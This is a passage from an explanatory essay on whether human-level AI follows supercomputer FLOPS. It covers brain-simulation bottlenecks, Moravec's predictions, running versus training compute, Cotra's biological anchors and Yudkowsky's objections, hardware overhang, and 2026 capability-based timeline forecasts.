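That is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPS, which is close to the roadmap's 10^22 for an electrophysiological model and more than ten thousand times Markram's figure. An exaflop machine with enough memory could run the model, but it would take about nine hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

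### Why FLOPS is a poor guide

These estimates use the speed of the whole machine, but a brain simulation leaves most of that speed unused. Feng and colleagues measured 24.44 petaflops on LineShine, about 1% of the theoretical 64-bit speed of the nodes they used. That is close to the machine's HPCG score of 22 petaflops and far below its HPL score of 2,198 petaflops. The mouse cortex model ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops, less than 2% of Fugaku's HPL speed.

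The first problem is fitting the network into memory. For each synapse, a program normally stores the neuron it leads to, its strength and the delay before a signal arrives. At four bytes per value, 10^14 synapses take up 1.2 petabytes, not counting any index for finding them. Synapses that learn need more memory, because the program must also store their recent activity.

Feng and colleagues mostly avoided storing synapses. Their model draws connections with a random-number generator, and whenever a neuron fires, the program restarts the generator from the same seed to get the same connections again. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on part of the brain. This method works only because the connections are random and never change. A real person's synapses aren't generated from a seed, so an emulation would have to store them all, and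 keep updating them if the emulated brain were to learn.

Even when the network fits in memory, the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. When a spike reaches a few thousand synapses, the program has to look up each one, find the receiving neuron somewhere else in memory and add a small number to its voltage. That is one or two operations for each piece of data. A LineShine node can fetch about a trillion 64-bit numbers from its fastest memory and perform about 120 trillion operations per second. Unlike HPL, a spiking simulation can't provide the roughly 120 operations per number needed to keep the node busy.

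Traffic between nodes is another difficulty. The average spike message in the LineShine simulation was 357 bytes, but a supercomputer's network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages this small would use only about 4% of the available bandwidth if sent separately. They are also numerous, because each process had to reach about 19,000 others on average.

Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way and pass them on in several hops. They also make use of the time that signals in a brain take to arrive. If a spike isn't due at a distant neuron for another 50 time steps, the program can send it early while the processors do other work. These methods made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication software.

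Calculating while messages are on their way stops hiding the delay when each node has too little to calculate. This happens when researchers divide the same brain among more nodes to speed up a simulation. When Feng and colleagues spread half a brain over 9,216 nodes, they kept 93% of the ideal speed-up, but with 18,432 nodes they kept only 71%. A whole brain would presumably lose efficiency in the same way at around 37,000 nodes, which is more than LineShine has. To run in real time, a model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds also has to complete 10,000 steps every second, including any messages that can't wait.

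Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for mammals in general. They see memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power. Golosio and colleagues likewise name spike communication as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

Different hardware can help a lot. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports a model of a small patch of cortex running 22.7 times faster than real time on Graphcore chips, which keep data in memory next to their processing cores. Steve Furber designed SpiNNaker, a British machine for brain models, with an emphasis on the links between processors. He told Scientific American that conventional supercomputers have connections much less suited to modelling brains in real time. A machine like these could be the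 first to run a human-sized network in real time without ranking near the top of the TOP500.

Even real time may be too slow for research. Wang and Aimone note that learning takes seconds or longer, while some changes in the brain's structure take months. At the speed Lu and colleagues reached, simulating one day would take two to four months.

### A human-sized network and a human brain

The LineShine model is the size of a human brain but has little in common with any particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small volumes and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons belong in each. They took the likelihood of a connection between any two volumes from a second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. Within each volume, they used a standard circuit of simple neurons and drew the connections at random.

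Those scans can supply at most about 400 million connection values, one for each pair of volumes. The model has 10^14 synapses, or about 250,000 for every value, so the rest of the detail is set at random. Two people with the same scans would get the same model, even if they had different memories and skills.

The work could still help with the team's goal of studying epilepsy, where the overall pattern of firing may matter more than any single connection. Markus Diesmann, who works on the planned JUPITER simulation, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't, which is a good reason to build them at full size. The mathematician Thomas Nowotny warned in the same Futurism article that making a simulation as large as a brain doesn't make it a simulation of the brain.

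Modha joked in 2009 that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a thinking system. Tests of the largest simulations since then have covered scaling, firing patterns and brain scans. None of the runs in the table showed anything like human ability.

The models supported by the best data are often much smaller. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one human cortical hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons, about one for every 3,000 in a real hemisphere. The model represents each area of the cortex by a single small circuit adapted to the local anatomy. It predicts measurements ranging from the firing of single neurons to coordination between whole areas, and doesn't need an exaflop machine.

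### What is missing besides compute

Zanichelli and colleagues describe three kinds of data that an emulation needs and researchers still lack.

Wiring maps are the most advanced. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and have software trace every neuron through the stack. People then correct the mistakes. Several complete maps of adult fruit fly brains now exist, and maps of larval zebrafish brains are being corrected. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm to around $100 for recent zebrafish work.

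At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are bigger and more complicated than those of a zebrafish larva, so the real cost with today's methods would probably be higher. Images of even a small mammalian brain can take up an exabyte, 250 times the memory in IBM's forecast.

Recordings of neural activity are further behind. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by making active neurons glow, but methods that detect individual spikes reach only tens of thousands. Nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is a tenfold increase every eight or nine years, slower than the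 growth in top supercomputer speed over the same period.

The properties of individual cells may be the hardest gap to fill. An electron microscope shows that two neurons are connected, but reveals little about which chemicals pass between them, how strong the connection is or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Recordings of neural activity could help fill in these values, but very few data sets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Many different sets of values can also produce the same recorded activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what the others do, which is far from possible across a human brain.

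Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Arkhipov lists these among the mouse model's omissions, along with learning and detailed sensory input. He also told GeekWire that realistic models will need much more experimental data, and that a model can run without being accurate.

Small animals provide the best evidence that compute isn't the main obstacle. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a single GPU can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, yet neither the worm nor the fly has been fully emulated. Current worm models reproduce specific behaviours, and fly models reproduce known circuit activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to complete and test emulations of such animals first, partly to find out which biological details matter. In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, however, hardware was usually the last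 requirement to be met under the main assumptions.

Based on trends in supercomputing and brain measurement, Jun Igarashi of RIKEN expects whole-brain simulations to be feasible by 2030 for mice and by 2040 for non-human primates. Simulating a human brain would take roughly ten times more computing power than simulating a non-human primate's. That would be feasible in about 2045 if top supercomputer performance grows tenfold every 5.4 years, its average since 2008, or in about 2053 at the slower pace since Frontier.

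## Does human-level AI follow once the hardware exists?

AI that doesn't copy a brain needs no brain scans or cell measurements, so human-level AI could in principle follow the hardware much sooner than an emulation would. But by Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOPS, Roadrunner was fast enough to match a human brain in 2008, and language models that could pass for educated writers came more than a decade later. Most of that delay comes from the computing needed to train a system, which the early forecasts left out.

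### Why Moravec expected AI to follow hardware

In 1998, Moravec argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Much of his evidence came from robot vision, his own field. At 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of a grey-scale image, as smart bombs did, and at 100 MIPS it could steer a van along a road. Programs that read printed text also improved as computers got faster. In the late 1980s they ran at 10 MIPS and used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. At 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

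Computers also became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, while AI made little visible progress. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed the slow progress to shrinking budgets. AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Their budgets fell as fast as prices, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Budgets stopped falling around 1990, and the available power rose to more than 100 MIPS by 1997.

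Chess is a rough control for this explanation because, thanks to the game's prestige, chess programs ran on big computers and custom chips throughout the stall. They improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Moravec, that improvement took a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

These cases are good evidence that a shortage of computing power can hold AI back, but weaker evidence that human-level AI will follow when the shortage ends, because Moravec chose tasks that programmers had already solved. Nobody in 1998 knew whether the remaining tasks would be as easy to solve.

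### What Moravec predicted

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10^13 operations per second. He projected that if growth continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Ten years later, he had raised the estimate to 10^14, based on the retina, and expected $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s.

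Readers disagree about whether Moravec was forecasting AI or only hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict "strong AI" for about 2010. Others consider this a misreading, since 2010 was Moravec's date for the supercomputer hardware. Moravec's book also refers to human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028, though that may mean only the computing power of a personal computer. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

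The 1998 essay supports the later dates. It gives the 2020s for suitable computers and describes humanlike robots as possible "before the middle of the next century". So 2010 is best read as the earliest date when someone could have bought the hardware for $10 million.

The dates were good forecasts of hardware. In 2008, a supercomputer with nearly 10^13 FLOPS on the HPL benchmark cost about $10 million, and a $1,000 share of an H100 now provides about 4 × 10^13 FLOPS at 16-bit precision.

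Moravec was less successful at predicting who would pay. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but AI companies now spend billions of dollars on their computers. They can justify this because they can copy what a machine has learned and sell millions of copies. Moravec's own essay described big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would do the learning once for all the robots.

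### Running compute and training compute

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running compute is the rate, in FLOPS, at which the finished model does arithmetic. Training compute is the total arithmetic, in FLOP, that developers use to adjust the parameters until the model predicts text well or succeeds at tasks.

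Rough formulas for the two are

running compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running a model takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Training also works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Only active parameters count because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token.

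Meta, for example, trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI gives.

An exaflop machine running at full speed for a year performs

10^18 FLOPS × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = about 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That was a very large training run in 2023. By 2025 the largest runs were more than ten times as big.

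| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Years on a fully used exaflop machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 15 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 16 |
| A leading model of 2026, speculative | 1.3 × 10^27 | 41 |

All rows except the last are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is little more than a guess. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but companies rarely publish their training compute. The last row comes from the essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and forecasts 2 × 10^28 for a model in 2028. An exaflop machine would need more than 600 years to train the 2028 model.

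Training normally uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the exaflop in the table is a low-precision one. Real clusters also achieve only about 40% of their theoretical speed, which makes each duration in the last column 2.5 times as long.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Finishing a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months takes a sustained speed of 55 exaflops, which requires hardware with a theoretical peak of nearly 140 exaflops. One exaflop is therefore far from enough to train a leading model.

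Moravec had the right idea about training but underestimated how much computation it would take. He reckoned that a factory computer a thousand times faster than his estimate for the brain would be plenty. Such a computer would run at 10^17 operations per second and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. GPT-4's training took about seven times that many, and Grok 4's took about 160 times as many.

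### How much compute a present model uses

Companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their parameter counts, but the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the smaller V4-Flash 284 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports the speed of this model on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators. A single user got 88.6 tokens per second, so

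2 × 13 billion × 88.6 = 2.3 × 10^12 FLOPS

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it outputs 62 tokens per second and ranks just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

| Model and use | Tokens per second | Running compute, FLOPS | Compared with 10^15 | Compared with 10^18 |
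|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one user | 88.6 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 430 times less | 430,000 times less |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 64 users together | 1,327 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 29 times less | 29,000 times less |
| Kimi K3, one stream of text | 62 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 78 times less | 78,000 times less |

A model that ranked near the best in the world in mid-2026 therefore did about a hundredth as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, and less than a ten-thousandth of 10^18 FLOPS.

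The formula leaves out the work of reading the model's instructions and comparing each new token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when documents are long. Besides producing text, a brain sees, moves a body and learns as it goes, so these figures don't prove that 10^13 FLOPS is enough for everything a person does.

The hardware also has to be much faster than the arithmetic alone would require, because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data, as they do in brain simulations. Four MI250s have a combined theoretical speed of about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPS at 16 bits. Running V4-Flash for one user took less than 0.2% of that speed, and running it for 64 users took about 2.4%.

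Even so, Roadrunner could have done the arithmetic for a present-day model in 2008. Running Kimi K3 at 62 tokens per second would have required little more than 1% of Roadrunner's measured speed, though moving the parameters around would have made it much slower in practice. Training GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have taken Roadrunner about 650 years.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shifted the argument from the compute needed to run an AI system to the compute needed to train one. Cotra wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated the total compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, and lowered that requirement for later years as algorithms improve.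 She then used trends in spending and chip prices to project the largest training run anyone could afford each year.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, the "anchors", and gave each a weight.

One anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 30. That is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOPS the total is 10^24 FLOP. Another is the computation performed by the brains of all our animal ancestors, on the theory that evolution was one long training run. That comes to more than 10^40 FLOP, nearly all of it in tiny worms. Other anchors fall between these extremes and assume a neural network that runs at roughly the speed of a brain. For these, the total depends on how many examples the network needs and how long it must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Training on a task with feedback after a second takes far less computation than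 training on one with feedback after a year.

According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the estimates earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast AI progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

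GPT-4's training used about 20 times the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP without producing a system that could replace people in most jobs. But this test of the anchor depends on the brain estimate. If the brain performs 10^18 FLOPS instead of 10^15, thirty years of brain activity comes to 10^27 FLOP, about the size suggested for the largest training runs of 2026. Someone who still believes the 10^18 figure could therefore say that the lifetime anchor is only now being reached, though that forecast would be very different from one based on the first exaflop machine.

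### What the anchors got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, finds that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and in computing per dollar fairly well. But Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. The forecast assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while the measured rate was closer to 200%, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year.

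Cotra had based the assumption mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers from different years and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of about two and a half years, because nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later research showed that the rate of progress differs by a factor of ten between tasks, and that progress had been slow on AlexNet's task because researchers had already found most of the easy gains.

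The effect on the date follows from a formula like the one for supercomputers, except that two lines now move towards each other:

years until affordable = G / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

*G* is the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the compute of the largest affordable training run and the compute required for human-level AI. The largest run grows by a factor of *c* each year, and better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of *a* each year. The product *ca* is the annual growth factor of "effective compute".

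The 2026 review puts the 2020 gap in effective compute at about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in 22 years, by 2042. Cotra's median was later than that because the model included a slowdown in growth. Measured growth from 2020 to 2025 was 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in under 12 years, around 2032. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

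So this forecast, like the long-range supercomputer projections, failed because it assumed the wrong growth rate, though the error was in the opposite direction. The anchors mattered much less. According to the review, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result.

Two critics had identified the weakness in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and based her estimate of it on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates of improvement.

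### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it is a mistake to predict AGI from hardware trends. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first but know almost nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who searches for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

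His best-known illustration is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows chips and brains use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their FLOPS sounds reasonable only because we understand so little about how either one thinks.

He was confident that a mind could run on less computing than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only a short series of steps in a fraction of a second and relies on enormous numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones with the same total number of operations, while the reverse often isn't possible. A chip should therefore need much less computing than a brain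 for some tasks.

Karnofsky replies in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that estimates like Cotra's can still give a date by which AI will probably have arrived, though he accepts many of the criticisms. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, and becomes affordable in 2050, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper method by then. Not knowing what better methods exist doesn't undermine this bound, because a better method would only bring the date forward. Cotra made a similar argument but also saw causes of delay, such as data, testing and regulation, so she used the result as a rough central estimate.

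Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if brute force works at all, which he doubted. He mostly suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. He also noted that a median of 2050 fits Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

The bound fails if it uses running compute alone. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue claims that if the top supercomputers could do 10^19 operations per second, AGI would probably already exist. A footnote notes that ten of Google's TPU v4 pods, its AI supercomputers of 2021, could reach that speed. Five years later, that much computing has not been enough by itself to produce a complete substitute for a human worker.

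The bound has held up much better when applied to training compute. Bigger training runs kept producing better models long after GPT-3, contrary to Yudkowsky's suspicion, and the 2026 review finds no paradigm change so far on the scale he expected. But he also argued that either deep learning would pay off soon or researchers would find something else, and that AGI would come before 2050 in both cases. The review concludes that this argument is basically right.

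The analogy with watts seems too strong to me. A FLOP budget, unlike a figure of twenty watts, indicates how large a network someone can train, and larger budgets have repeatedly produced better models. Yudkowsky's point does hold for the absolute amount of compute, since no measurement of a brain would have predicted Kimi K3's running compute or Grok 4's training compute.

### Falling requirements and the hardware overhang

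The required compute, X in the original argument, has no fixed value because algorithmic progress can lower it quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, depending on how it runs, performs on a par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. Both are base models, which haven't had the final training that turns them into assistants, and their reports came out only months apart. By the formula above, the newer model does between a sixth and a third of the arithmetic per token.

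Prices show the same trend over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the decline.

More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, perhaps because xAI lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* compares only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it also ran many experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion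 in 2025.

Hardware and ideas are hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms partly by testing them at scale, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of these experiments. Moravec's claim that AI follows the hardware available to researchers may therefore be true of algorithms as well.

Falling requirements can also create a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power already exists when someone finds a new method. Training an AI system now almost automatically creates an overhang for running it. A cluster that completes 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days sustains about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOPS. Counting arithmetic alone, it could then run 4.5 million simultaneous streams of text from a model with the size and speed of Kimi K3. Memory and communication limits would greatly reduce that number, but the developer could still run many copies on the first day. The first human-level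 system is therefore likely to arrive as a large workforce, rather than as the single machine matching one person that is assumed in brain-based forecasts.

An overhang in training compute is harder to find today because developers already use about as much compute as they can get. One existed before 2010, when most AI researchers still trained small models on ordinary machines. According to the 2026 review, training compute began to grow much faster around 2010. Researchers could catch up quickly because the hardware already existed. The review identifies only one other clear break, in about 2024, when companies began letting models use more compute to reason before answering. Progress has otherwise been fairly smooth, which people who worried about a large overhang did not expect.

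### The record to late 2026

The best current models are very strong at some kinds of work and unreliable at others. Measurements by the research group METR showed that in February 2026 they could complete software tasks that take a human expert several hours, approaching a full day. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts made in January felt much too conservative within a couple of months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and a surge in AI revenue among the year's main developments, but also discusses how AI still struggles to run a business.

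The most direct test of human-level work in an ordinary job comes from Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. In November 2026 it reported that none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its combined index of benchmarks. A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still be unable to replace an employee, though Epoch AI is a research organisation with demanding work, so the result doesn't show that the models would fail in most jobs.

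Moravec's forecasts have held up better than most from 1988 or 1998. AI became useful across a wide range of intellectual work in the decade when he expected cheap hardware, and it did so through learning programs that used far more computing power than earlier ones. People who expected progress to come mainly from hand-written knowledge were wrong. A forecast that AI would stay where it was would have been much less accurate than his.

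The record gives much less support to the idea that AI advances when supercomputers reach a particular number of FLOPS. Top performance passed 10^13 around the turn of the century, 10^14 soon afterwards and 10^15 in 2008, and AI made no unusual advance in those years. Frontier passed 10^18 in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, but the timing was a coincidence, because OpenAI trained its models on clusters of AI chips and Frontier's 64-bit HPL speed had no effect on them.

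No later event fits the threshold either. Models have improved with each generation, but they gained different abilities at different times, so a forecaster can't name a single year when human-level AI followed the hardware. For example, models could code early on but still can't run a business. Even if they have all of these abilities by 2030, the last step will probably have been better training, long after the compute to run them became available.

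### What forecasters use instead

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do and extend that trend. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

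The group first based its forecasts on METR's time horizons, which measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether the trend will speed up before it reaches that level, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other measures. One is the leading AI company's revenue, which is easy to observe but also depends on profit margins and on how much computing goes to customers. The other, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

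The simplest version assumes that the speed-up beyond normal pace, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The result is

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

which points to spring 2028. This calculation has no brain estimate in it, but it is as sensitive to its inputs as the old ones were. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and a doubling time of three and a half months is consistent with their answers. With those values, only nine months remain. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 with a five-month doubling time, the wait is 44 months, until early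 2030.

An Automated Coder is also a narrower goal than human-level AI. The group uses a larger model to forecast progress from one to the other, and its forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows developers down.

Compute remains an important input in that larger model because it affects how fast AI improves, and a slowdown in data centre construction delays the forecast date. But the estimate of how much compute the target requires is now based on measured abilities, whereas Moravec based his on the retina and Cotra based hers on the brain. The group also writes that treating training compute as one number that determines ability seems increasingly doubtful, since developers now divide their computing between initial training, later training on tasks, experiments and longer reasoning.
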